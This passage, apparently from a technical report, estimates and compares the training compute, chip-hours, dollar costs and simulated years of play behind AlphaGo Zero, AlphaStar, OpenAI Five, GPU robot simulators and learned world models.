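The calculation also leaves out the search used to test new networks. After every 1,000 batches, the developers played the new network against the best one so far in 400 games, again with 1,600 simulations per move. Over the whole run, these tests come to 1.24 million games and about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 4% of the self-play total but 22 times the compute used for all the gradient updates.

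The estimate for self-play search falls to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP with 150 moves per game and 800 evaluations per move, and rises to 3.9 × 10^23 with 250 moves and 1,600 evaluations. The same calculation for the three-day run, which used a smaller network and 4.9 million games, gives 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the total for the 40-day run, so confusing the two runs would cause a larger error than any of these assumptions.

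### What OpenAI and Epoch AI counted

OpenAI found that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet took 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero's figure must be roughly 1,600 to 1,750, or about 1.4 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is more than 200 times the figure for gradient updates, so it must include search. It is a little under half of the search total calculated above, which is within OpenAI's stated margin of a factor of two to three. Either assuming 800 simulations per move or counting a multiply-add as one operation would explain most of the gap, but OpenAI's worked examples don't include AlphaGo Zero, so they don't show which explanation is right.

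OpenAI counted only the updates when it estimated DQN's compute. If only the updates were counted for AlphaGo Zero too, its compute would be about 1,300 times AlexNet's rather than 300,000 times, and well below the 79 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI lists for Google's translation system.

There is a good case for including the search, because AlphaGo Zero had to compute its own training data, while AlexNet learned from pictures that people had already taken and labelled. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's data would have been much worse. The finished network's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. But if search counts, part of the 300,000-fold growth comes from a switch to training data that machines had to compute.

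Epoch AI's general rule for counting operations has no term for self-play. If it is applied literally to AlphaGo Zero, it gives only the 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP calculated above for the updates. But Epoch AI's report *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so Epoch AI must have included the search. An early version of its dataset ranked AlphaGo Zero as the largest training run until August 2021, ahead of GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so its estimate was probably close to the one above or somewhat higher.

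Other entries seem to leave out self-play. Epoch AI's table of chips used in training lists AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi, at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP and 5,064 chips. DeepMind used 5,000 of those chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. Even at a modest 10^13 operations per second each, the 5,064 chips would perform 1.1 × 10^20 operations in 36 minutes, and training took many hours. The listed figure is closer to the compute for AlphaZero's updates alone, since 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP with the 20-block network on a Go board.

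The same table lists OpenAI Five at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP and 1,536 chips. The FLOP figure is Berner and colleagues' figure for optimization alone, and the chip count is the peak number of optimizer GPUs, so here the two columns describe the same machines. By these entries, OpenAI Five used about 600 times as much compute as AlphaZero, but the table leaves out most of AlphaZero's computation.

### AlphaStar: one agent or a league of twelve

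AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached grandmaster level in 2019. DeepMind did not publish the total training compute in FLOP, but it reported that each agent trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. DeepMind trained 12 agents, which it called a league. Three were main agents, one for each playable race, and were meant to become the strong players. The other nine were exploiter agents, which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the rest of the league. The main agents improved by learning to beat the exploiters.

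For the whole league, the hardware formula gives:

12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 boards × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The 33% utilization rate is OpenAI's usual assumption. The peak rate is the one Google originally advertised for a four-chip board. Google's later documentation lists a per-chip rate that would raise the total by 17%.

Public estimates have read "32 TPUs" both as 32 chips and as 32 boards, and reading it as chips divides the result by four. DeepMind's description of the equipment shows that it means boards. Each agent had 16 devices with eight cores each for choosing actions, and a learner with 128 cores, for a total of 256 cores. A third-generation chip has two cores, so 256 cores require 128 chips, or 32 boards of four chips each.

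Half of the cores therefore chose actions and half updated the weights. A figure that covers optimization alone, like the one for OpenAI Five, would include only the learner. These choices change the total as follows, in FLOP:

| Work included | 32 boards per agent | 32 chips per agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, learner only | 8.4 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^21 |
| One agent, all cores | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 × 10^21 |
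| Three main agents, all cores | 5.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Whole league, learners only | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Whole league, all cores | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^22 |

The largest total is 96 times the smallest, although every calculation uses the same 44 days and the same utilization. The total for the whole league is the best estimate of the compute behind the published result. DeepMind tested the main agents against people, but those agents trained on games played in the league, and without the exploiters they would have had different opponents.

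The 33% utilization assumed for all the cores may be too high. If the cores that chose actions ran at a third of the learner's utilization, as the estimate for OpenAI Five suggests happened there, the league's total falls to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

An early estimate that circulated online was far higher, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It was for a previous version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind had reported training in a 14-day league with 16 TPUs per agent. The estimate came from multiplying these numbers by 600 agents. But the league had grown gradually, with new agents branching off from existing ones, so most of the 600 can't have trained for the full 14 days.

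### The three systems side by side

To compare systems on the same basis, the estimates below add generation compute to optimization compute for each one and leave out test games and simulation compute. Leaving out simulation makes little difference for AlphaGo Zero, because applying the rules of Go takes very little compute. It understates what OpenAI Five required, because running the games took 30% of that project's budget.

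For updates alone, OpenAI Five used about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With generation included, AlphaGo Zero used three to four times as much as OpenAI Five on the central estimates. AlphaStar's range overlaps with both others, mainly because its utilization is unknown and ranges from 10% to 50% in the table.

| System | Published figure | What it includes | Generation + optimization (FLOP) | Plausible range (FLOP) |
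|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (6.7 × 10^22 FLOP) | Gradient updates on GPUs | 9 × 10^22 | 0.8–1.0 × 10^23 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | None from DeepMind; OpenAI's analysis implies 1.4–1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Self-play search, and probably updates | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.2–3.9 × 10^23 |
| AlphaStar, league of 12 | No FLOP total; 32 TPUs per agent for 44 days | TPUs that chose actions and updated weights | 2.0 × 10^23 | 0.6–3 × 10^23 |

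## Chips, days and dollars

Developers who don't publish a total in FLOP often report the number of chips they used or how long training took, and less often what it cost. Another team can use these figures to judge how large a cluster it would need and how long it would have to wait. None of them measures computation, and converting one into another always requires more information.

Elapsed time is the time on the clock between the start and the end of training. Chip-hours combine it with the number of chips:

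chip-hours = number of chips × hours each chip was in use

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a standard test of a learning method, with five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, takes over 1,000 GPU-days. That is about 250 runs of four days each. The total is the same whether a laboratory finishes in four days with 250 GPUs or a student takes almost three years with one.

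| Known | Wanted | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip-hours | Hours each chip was in use |
| Elapsed time | Chip-hours | Number of chips at each stage, and any pauses |
| Chip-hours | FLOP | Peak rate and utilization |
| Chip-hours | Dollars | Price per chip-hour, and its date |
| Dollars | FLOP | All of the last two rows |

### AlphaZero's few hours

Elapsed training time means little without a chip count, as AlphaZero shows. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the champion programs Stockfish in chess after four hours of training and Elmo in shogi after less than two. During those hours, 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network.

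DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and continued well past these points. The full runs took:

| Game | Hours to overtake an earlier program | Hours for the full run | Self-play TPU-hours | Training TPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 (Stockfish) | 9 | 45,000 | 576 |
| Shogi | Under 2 (Elmo) | 12 | 60,000 | 768 |
| Go | 8 (AlphaGo Lee) | 34 | 170,000 | 2,176 |

The last two columns give the number of chips multiplied by the hours of the full run. Even the first four hours of chess training used 20,000 TPU-hours of self-play, so a single TPU would have needed more than two years to play the same games.

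The reported numbers are consistent with each other. The full chess run included 44 million games, which works out to about 3.7 TPU-seconds per game. If each TPU worked on one search at a time, that is enough for about 90 moves, counting both players, at the reported 40 milliseconds per move.

Comparing training compute by days can be badly misleading. AlphaGo Zero's longer run took 40 days, 28 times as long as AlphaZero's run on Go. It played only 1.4 times as many games, with a network about twice as large. It used 1,600 simulations per move, or possibly 800, compared with AlphaZero's 800. If the games were equally long, AlphaGo Zero's search took only three to six times as much arithmetic, so most of the difference in training time must come from the hardware.

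### Why more chips save less and less time

Self-play games don't depend on one another, so they can run on thousands of chips at once. Updates to the network have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. A developer can use more chips for each update by enlarging the batch and splitting it among them. This shortens training only if the larger batch improves each update enough that the network needs fewer updates.

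The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average gradient over all the data the network could learn from. Gradients from single examples point in different directions, so a small batch gives a noisy estimate, and a larger batch averages out more of the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic but hardly changes the update.

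McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use a quantity called the gradient noise scale to predict where this happens. Its simpler form is:

gradient noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient and |G|² is its squared length. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances over all the weights. If the noise scale is 1,000, the gradient estimated from a batch of 1,000 examples has an expected squared error equal to |G|². The full definition also accounts for how sharply the model's error curves in each direction, but the two versions usually differ only by a small constant factor.

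With the best step size, the progress from one update is:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

With a noise scale of 1,000, a batch of 100 gives 9% of the maximum progress, a batch of 1,000 gives 50% and a batch of 10,000 gives 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore speeds up training by a factor of 5.5, and the second by a factor of only 1.8.

Averaged over a whole run, this gives a trade between the number of update steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

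(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and the fewest examples that could reach the same level of performance. Their ratio, E_min / S_min, is the critical batch size, which the noise scale roughly predicts. Steps largely determine the elapsed time and examples the amount of computation:

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Examples ÷ minimum |
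|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Raising the batch to ten times that size cuts the time by less than half and multiplies the computation by 5.5.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", so the evidence for the formula is mainly experimental. They trained networks on images, text and games with a range of batch sizes, tuning the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for most of them. The trade-off curves usually fitted well, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 examples for a small image network to millions for Dota 2.

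The Dota 2 figure is the least certain. The full five-on-five game had a noise scale of at least 10 million, but measuring its trade-off curve would have cost too much, so McCandlish and colleagues used the batch size of the OpenAI Five project as a lower bound.

The critical batch size typically grows tenfold or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. Extra chips that would be mostly wasted in the first week may therefore be worth having later.

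### OpenAI Five's batch-size experiment

Berner and colleagues measured this trade-off for OpenAI Five in runs that covered about the first week of training. They compared a baseline batch of 123,000 timesteps with larger batches, including the 983,000-timestep batch they used for Rerun, the agent they later trained from scratch. A larger batch needed proportionally more machines to play the games and choose actions, and more GPUs for the updates.

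They compared how many versions of the network each run went through before reaching a given TrueSkill rating. On this scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. With eight times the batch size, training reached a rating of 175 in about 1/2.5 as many steps. Each step used eight times the compute, so the faster run used about 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times the compute to reach the same skill.

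At that rate, Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun, which they say took two months, would have taken five with the smaller batch. They suspect it would have taken even longer, because the speed-up from the larger batch seemed to increase with the agent's skill. They also didn't tune the learning rate for each batch size, so the comparison may understate how quickly some of them can train.

The trade-off formula supports their suspicion. A speed-up of 2.5 implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 timesteps early in training. If the critical batch size later rose to 10 million, the same eightfold increase would give a speed-up of 7.4, and the faster run would use only 1.1 times the compute. If the 10 million figure includes the observations of the five heroes separately, it corresponds to 2 million timesteps, and the faster run would use 1.4 times the compute. The factor of 3.2 therefore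 applies to early training and probably overstates the extra compute over a whole run.

The compute a team uses therefore depends partly on its deadline. A team with a match in two months may reasonably choose a large batch, while a team with a year could train an equally good agent with less compute. The difference between their totals would reflect how much extra compute each was willing to use to finish sooner, since the task was equally hard for both.

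A very long training run can be a poor choice because better chips and methods become available while it is under way, so a team that starts later may finish with a better model. Epoch AI has used trends in chips, training methods and budgets to estimate the longest training time worth choosing.

### Training time and calendar time

OpenAI Five's run lasted 296 days, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but the agent trained for only 180 of them. Berner and colleagues attribute the gap to restarts and to returns to earlier versions of the agent. Using 296 days instead of 180 in the hardware formula would raise the compute total by 64%. The longer period still matters for planning, since another team developing a similar system should expect interruptions.

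Berner and colleagues say Rerun took two months, but the dates they give, 18 May and 12 June 2019, are only 25 days apart. The other figures fit two months better. Each optimizer GPU handled 1,920 timesteps, so a batch of 983,000 needed 512 GPUs. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days for optimization, so each GPU would have averaged 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s over 25 days or 4.9 × 10^12 over 60. The original run used at least as many GPUs and averaged no more than 8.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, which Rerun would have exceeded if it had taken only 25 days.

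### What a dollar figure includes

A dollar figure may be the price of renting the chips, the cost of using chips the developer owns, or the price of buying them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates all three for large training runs.

The simplest way to estimate the dollar cost is to multiply the number of chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly rental price. This suits a team that would have to rent, but it tends to overstate the cost for companies that own their chips or have negotiated a discount.

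A developer that owns its chips can use them again after the run. Cottier and colleagues therefore charge the run only for the value the hardware loses while training, a method called amortization, and add the cost of electricity. For the hardware, they use:

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

Chips lose value at an annual rate of 0.32 as better ones appear, and there are 8,760 hours in a year. If a chip with its share of the server and network is worth $30,000 at the start, each hour of training on it therefore costs about $1.10 before electricity. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average.

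The purchase price is far higher than either. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips and other equipment used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run itself cost $40 million in amortized hardware and electricity. The purchase price is relevant to whether a company can enter the field, and the cost of the run to the economics of a particular model.

The dollar cost of a training run depends on when it is priced, for two reasons. Inflation changes what a dollar is worth, so Cottier and colleagues convert their figures to 2023 dollars. They also assume that better chips raise the performance a dollar buys by about 38% a year, so repeating a run on new chips five years later would cost about a fifth as much.

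### AlphaStar for $3.24 million

Agarwal and colleagues estimated what an independent researcher would pay to repeat the training of AlphaStar's league. They multiplied the 12 agents by 32 TPUs each, 44 days (1,056 hours) and Google's hourly price of $8:

12 × 32 × 1,056 × $8 = $3,244,032

The calculation is right, although it refers to the TPUs as "chips". DeepMind's unit was a four-chip board, and $8 was the hourly price of one board. The calculation therefore covers about 1.6 million chip-hours at $2 each.

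Agarwal and colleagues point out that the estimate excludes evaluation and the search for good training settings. It also covers only the cost of TPU time, not staff or any separate machines that ran the StarCraft games. Such machines could add a lot to the cost, as they did for OpenAI Five.

The TPU time probably cost DeepMind well under $3.24 million. That figure uses the public price at the time of the 2022 paper, although the system was trained by 2019. DeepMind also belongs to Google, which makes the chips.

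### The cost of recent frontier runs

For some language models, outsiders know more about the chips and the dates than about the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 directly from these, with a low and a high value for each input:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour

At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the final training run would take about 185 million chip-hours and cost about $390 million. The cost ranges from $130 million with every input at its low value to $1.2 billion with every input at its high value, but either extreme is unlikely. The estimate excludes the experiments that prepared for the run.

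Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. One calculation multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. A second, based on the depreciation of purchased chips and the cost of electricity, gives the same figure. Their agreement is some evidence for the hourly price but not for the number of hours, because both calculations use the same uncertain estimate of hours. Electricity is a small part of the total. The estimated 310 gigawatt-hours would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

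Grok 4's estimated cost is about 12 times GPT-4's, before any adjustment for inflation. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016. At that rate, cost would have risen eightfold in the roughly 28 months between the two models. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that, as of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4, while the same trend would have predicted about 18 times. The database has cost estimates for only some models, which may explain the shortfall.

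A company's total spending is much larger than the cost of one run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but not all of it was for training.

The price of computation also varies too much for a dollar total to show how much compute was used. AlphaStar's league used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and would cost an estimated $3.24 million to replicate, which is 6 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Applying Grok 4's rate to AlphaStar's $3.24 million would overestimate AlphaStar's compute about 16-fold.

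## How parallel simulation turns days into years of play

Chip-hours and dollars describe what a developer spent on machines. For game-playing agents, developers often also report how much play those machines produced, and the totals can be startling. After its April 2019 match, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five had experienced about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. This is simulated experience, the in-game time that passes during training, added up over all the copies of the game. It depends on three quantities:

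simulated experience = parallel copies × speed factor × elapsed time

The speed factor is the number of in-game seconds that one copy of the game advances per real second. A thousand copies running at twice real-time speed produce 2,000 days of play per day, or about five and a half years. Four thousand copies running at half real-time speed produce the same amount. A total in years therefore doesn't show whether each copy ran fast or many copies ran at once.

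### OpenAI Five's 45,000 years

OpenAI also gives an average rate of 250 years of play per day. At that rate, 45,000 years of play take 180 days, which matches the active training time Berner and colleagues report rather than the ten calendar months.

At 250 years per day, the games together advanced 250 × 365 = 91,250 in-game seconds in every real second. Each game ran at about half of real time, a speed factor of 0.5, so the number of games running at once was:

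91,250 / 0.5 ≈ 180,000

Berner and colleagues used between 80,000 and 172,800 CPU cores to run the games, so each core handled one or two. For June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported 180 years of play per day on 128,000 cores. If the games already ran at half speed then, about 131,000 were running at once, almost exactly one per core.

Berner and colleagues found that running games at half speed let them run slightly more than twice as many at once. One likely reason is that the processor can work on other games while one waits for the network's next action. For example, a machine that can run 10 games at real time might run 21 at half speed, producing 10.5 seconds of play per second instead of 10. The gain per machine is small, but it is useful across a hundred thousand cores.

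The disadvantage is that running the game at half speed delays the data. A 45-minute match takes an hour and a half. The machines sent their data to the learner in pieces of 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play, and each piece took over a minute to produce. At full speed, the data would have been more recent when it arrived.

### A check against the batch rate

The learner's speed gives an independent estimate of how much play the system produced. Berner and colleagues say it processed a batch of about 2 million frames every 2 seconds, or about a million frames per second. That interval agrees with their other figures, since about 7 million gradient steps in 180 days is one step every 2.2 seconds.

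The word "frames" is ambiguous here. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, but the agent acts on every fourth frame, which makes 7.5 timesteps per in-game second. A million game frames per second would amount to only 91 years of play per day, little more than a third of the reported rate. Berner and colleagues must therefore mean timesteps:

10^6 / 7.5 ≈ 133,000 in-game seconds per second ≈ 365 years per day

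The 365-year figure is well above 250, mainly because it counts each team's play separately. One timestep covers the five heroes on one team, so each moment of a game could provide two timesteps for training. In 20% of games, an older version of the agent played one side. If training excluded the older versions' moves, the average game provided data for 1.8 teams, and 365 years of team play came from about 203 years of games.

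That leaves a gap of about a fifth, which the learner's use of the data could explain. The average number of times it used each timestep varied between 0.8 and 2.7. At 0.8, the games had to produce a quarter more data than the learner processed, which raises the figure from 203 years to 254. The batch rate is also rounded, and the batch size varied threefold during the run.

In June 2018 the learner processed about 60 batches of 1,048,576 observations per minute. The same calculation gives 213 years of games per day, compared with the reported 180. Because the earlier result was below the reported figure and this one is above it, rounding and changes in data use explain the gaps better than a systematic miscount does.

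### What one year counts

The number of years reported for the same training depends on how play is counted. NVIDIA and The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) each report two figures, 180 and 900 years per day. The higher figure comes from counting each of a team's five heroes separately. Counted that way, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years would become 225,000, with no extra games or computation.

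A self-play game has ten heroes, however, so counting each one separately should turn 180 years into 1,800, not 900. The 900 years may cover only one side of each game. Or the 180 years may already count each team separately, in which case the system played only 90 years of games per day. The batch rate favours the first explanation, because with 90 years of games the learner would have had to use each timestep more than twice, when the target was about once.

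Some papers report frames or steps instead of years. A year of Dota 2 contains about 950 million game frames but only 240 million timesteps, so anyone converting such a figure needs to know whether it is in frames or timesteps.

Playing time is also harder to compare when a system trains several agents. DeepMind reported that each agent in its 14-day AlphaStar league experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft II, equivalent to about 5,200 simultaneous games running in real time for all 14 days. OpenAI Five's total is 225 times as large, but it covers one agent trained for 180 days, while the 200 years cover one member of a league. Multiplying 200 years by all 600 agents would overstate the league's total, just as multiplying by 600 inflated the early FLOP estimate.

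### What limits the speed of a game

Adding computers increases the number of copies but doesn't necessarily make any one copy faster. A computer has to work out each moment of a game before it can move to the next, and some games need much more work per moment than others. OpenAI says the logic of Dota 2 takes milliseconds per frame, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go program. When each core ran one game at half speed, it had about 67 milliseconds per frame to run the game's rules and collect the information the network needed.

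Rendering images can slow a simulation even more. OpenAI Five did not use the game's pixels, and OpenAI estimated that rendering them would have taken thousands of GPUs. The whole system used 256 at the time.

The network can also delay the game, which in the simplest arrangement stops after each observation until the network returns an action. Berner and colleagues let the game continue to the next timestep while the network was still processing the previous one. At half speed, a timestep lasted about 0.27 real seconds, which gave the network time to respond without stopping the game. As a result, the agent's actions were always one timestep late, and its reaction time was between 167 and 267 milliseconds of game time.

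The amount of play a CPU core can simulate depends heavily on the game. OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota bot played about 300 years per day on 60,000 cores, or 5.0 years per thousand cores. The five-player system played 180 years per day on 128,000 cores, or 1.4 years per thousand. A one-on-one match has two heroes instead of ten, and each observation took about 3.3 kilobytes instead of 36.8. The cores came from different cloud providers and may have differed in speed, but this is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

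The comparison reverses if each hero's play is counted separately, making the later system the more productive one. The one-on-one games contained 600 hero-years of play per day, or 10 per thousand cores, and the later five-player games contained 1,800, or 14 per thousand cores.

### Moving the simulation onto the GPU

Copying data between CPUs and GPUs causes another delay. When the environment runs on CPUs, observations must be sent to the GPU and actions sent back to the CPU at every step. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot simulator from NVIDIA that avoids these transfers by calculating the physics, observations and rewards on the same GPU that runs and trains the network. An earlier simulator ran the physics on the GPU but sent the results to the CPU after every step to calculate observations and rewards.

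A GPU must simulate many thousands of objects at once to use its hardware well. Isaac Gym therefore puts thousands of copies of a robot into one scene and prevents them from affecting each other. For many robot tasks, this can shorten training from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on a single GPU, according to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025).

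Developers of these simulators usually report steps per second, summed over all the copies. The conversion to simulated experience then needs the length of a step:

simulated experience = steps per second × simulated time per step × elapsed time

In three of Isaac Gym's tasks, the robot receives a new action every 1/60 of a simulated second. At the top speeds that Makoviychuk and colleagues measured on one A100 GPU, this gives:

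| Task | Steps per second | Simulated seconds per real second | Simulated years per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot that runs | 700,000 | 11,700 | 32 |
| Humanoid, a two-legged robot that runs | 200,000 | 3,300 | 9 |
| Shadow Hand, a robot hand that turns a cube | 150,000 | 2,500 | 7 |

The hand simulation reached its highest total speed with 16,384 copies running in parallel. Each copy advanced about nine steps per second, or 0.15 times real speed. As with OpenAI Five, the years of simulated experience came from running many copies at once.

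Steps per second are hard to compare across tasks. At 250 years per day, OpenAI Five's games advanced about 680,000 timesteps per second in total, slightly fewer than Isaac Gym reached for Ant on a single GPU. But the ant robot has four legs with two joints each and runs on flat ground, which takes far less work to simulate than a match of Dota 2, so one GPU could not necessarily have replaced OpenAI's CPU cores. A timestep in Dota 2 also covers eight times as much simulated time as one in Ant.

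Makoviychuk and colleagues give a more useful comparison for a simulated human figure that learns to imitate recorded movements. Isaac Gym produced about 39 million samples in 6 minutes on a GPU, while PyBullet, another physics simulator, took about 30 hours on 16 CPU cores. The GPU version was about 300 times faster, though the gap would be smaller if the CPU version had more cores.

### When a GPU simulator is faster

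The advantage depends on having enough copies. *ReForge* (2026) compares CPU and GPU simulators for an agent called Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streaming video. The network ran and trained on the same GPU in every test, so only the simulator changed:

| Parallel environments | Steps per second with the GPU simulator | Training speed relative to the CPU simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,345 | 0.40 |
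| 256 | 29,815 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 125,546 | 1.62 |
| 4,096 | 401,060 | 4.53 |

With 64 environments, the GPU simulator took 71 microseconds per step and the CPU simulator took 11. Each round of steps on a GPU has a time overhead that is nearly the same for a few environments as for thousands. With that overhead spread across 4,096 environments, the GPU simulator's time per step fell to about 1.1 microseconds. The network's update took roughly as long, so further speedups to the simulator would have helped less and less.

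The kind of physics makes an even larger difference. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, the standard CartPole task of balancing a pole on a moving cart ran at 2.03 million steps per second on one GPU. Pushing a soft object in the same simulator ran at 8,860 steps per second, 229 times fewer, and using more than about 512 copies did not increase the speed further. The simulator has to calculate how the soft object deforms, whereas the cart and pole keep their shape.

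Cameras also slow GPU simulators. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes the successor to Isaac Gym, finds that rendering usually takes more computation than physics when robots learn from images. A 96-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory beyond 48 of the simulator's most realistic cameras, but simpler rendering methods allowed several thousand.

### What a speed test includes

A simulator's published speed can be far higher than its speed during training. *FALCON-S* (2026), which presents an aircraft simulator, reports about 74 million steps per second on one consumer GPU, compared with 10,000 on a 16-core CPU. In its training example, an agent learned from 150 million steps in just under five minutes, or roughly 500,000 steps per second. At top speed, the simulator could have produced those steps in about two seconds. Simulation took less than 10% of the training time, and gradient updates took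 most of the rest.

Isaac Lab's main benchmark avoids this problem by dividing the number of steps by the combined time for simulation and learning. On eight GPUs, Isaac Lab reached over 900,000 steps per second for a hand and arm that learned to lift objects, and over 1.6 million for an arm that learned to open a drawer. These speeds are lower than those in many simulation-only tests but more useful for estimating training time.

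*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator of ship traffic, shows how much the reported speed can depend on what counts as a step. On one H100 GPU, it ran at 9.2 million steps per second when an agent controlled one ship in each simulated world. The figure rose to 124.2 million when agents controlled every ship, because each ship's movement counted as a step, as with counting heroes in Dota 2. The simulator ran at 1.28 million steps per second in a more demanding test that also calculated full observations and checked for collisions.

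The apparent speedup over a CPU also depends on the test. An existing CPU simulator of the same traffic reached 3,153 steps per second with 32 processes. The 9.2 million figure is about 2,900 times as high, but *JaxNaviSim* reports a speedup of about 405 times in the more closely matched test.

Some environments still barely reach real time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition for simulated household robots. Six simulators sharing one GPU produced a total of 33 steps per second, where 30 steps make one simulated second. Their combined speed was 1.11 times real time, and each simulator ran at only 0.18 times real time. The CPU was the bottleneck, although the simulators also needed the GPU to draw what the robot saw. At this rate, one GPU would take about 40,000 years to produce 45,000 years of experience. Language-model agents can face similar limits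 when they wait for slow tools.

### Simulated years for a real hand

OpenAI used the software that trained OpenAI Five to teach a physical robot hand to turn a block in its palm, with all of the training done in simulation. OpenAI reported collecting about 100 years of simulated experience in about 50 hours. Together, the simulations ran at about 17,500 times real time, or almost three simulated seconds per real second for each of the 6,144 CPU cores. A later version that handled a Rubik's Cube trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

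A physical robot has a speed factor of one, so a single hand would have needed a century of continuous practice to gain the same experience. A hundred hands would have needed a year, and they would have worn out or broken in that time. Simulation avoids these problems, but it never matches the real world exactly. Developers therefore vary properties such as friction and mass between copies of the simulation, so that the agent doesn't rely on one set of values. The agent uses part of its simulated experience to learn to cope with these differences.

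Makoviychuk and colleagues later reproduced the block-turning task in Isaac Gym. Using a network that could remember earlier observations, they matched OpenAI's success in simulation after an average of about 6 hours on one A100. They report that OpenAI took 17 hours to reach this level on the 6,144 cores and eight V100 GPUs. At OpenAI's rate of two simulated years per hour, that is about 34 years of simulated play.

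Isaac Gym's total simulated time was probably much lower. Each step in its version of the OpenAI task simulated 1/20 of a second, so even at the 150,000 steps per second of the simpler hand task, 6 hours would yield only about five simulated years. The two systems used different physics and training settings, so they could need different amounts of experience to learn the same skill.

Makoviychuk and colleagues kept the reproduced hand in simulation, but they transferred other agents to real machines. In under 20 minutes on one GPU, they trained 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk over slopes and stairs, and then ran the trained network on the physical robot.

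### When a neural network is the simulator

All of these simulators follow rules that programmers wrote. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to generate the next frame from the recent frames and an action. An agent can practise inside the world it generates. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, creates a world from a written description and generates it at 24 frames per second as the user or agent moves around. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play and then trained an agent inside the model to collect diamonds, without any practice in the game itself.

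The conversion formula still applies, but simulation compute now consists of forward passes through a network. Unlike the game code of Dota 2, these are easy to count in FLOP. Suppose a learned simulator has a billion weights and represents each frame with 250 tokens. With one pass per token and 20 frames per second, each simulated second takes:

2 × 10^9 × 250 × 20 = 10^13 FLOP

A simulated year then takes 3.65 petaflop/s-days. To produce 45,000 years of play, this simulator would need about 164,000 petaflop/s-days, over 200 times the compute that OpenAI Five used for optimization. This total excludes the compute used to train the simulator, and it would be higher if the simulator needed several passes to generate each frame, as some do.

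## Why years of experience do not measure computation

Years of play measure experience, so their number stays the same whether ordinary game code or a learned simulator produces them. To get from experience to computation, an analyst also needs to know how much work the machines do for each piece of it:

total compute = experience × compute per unit of experience

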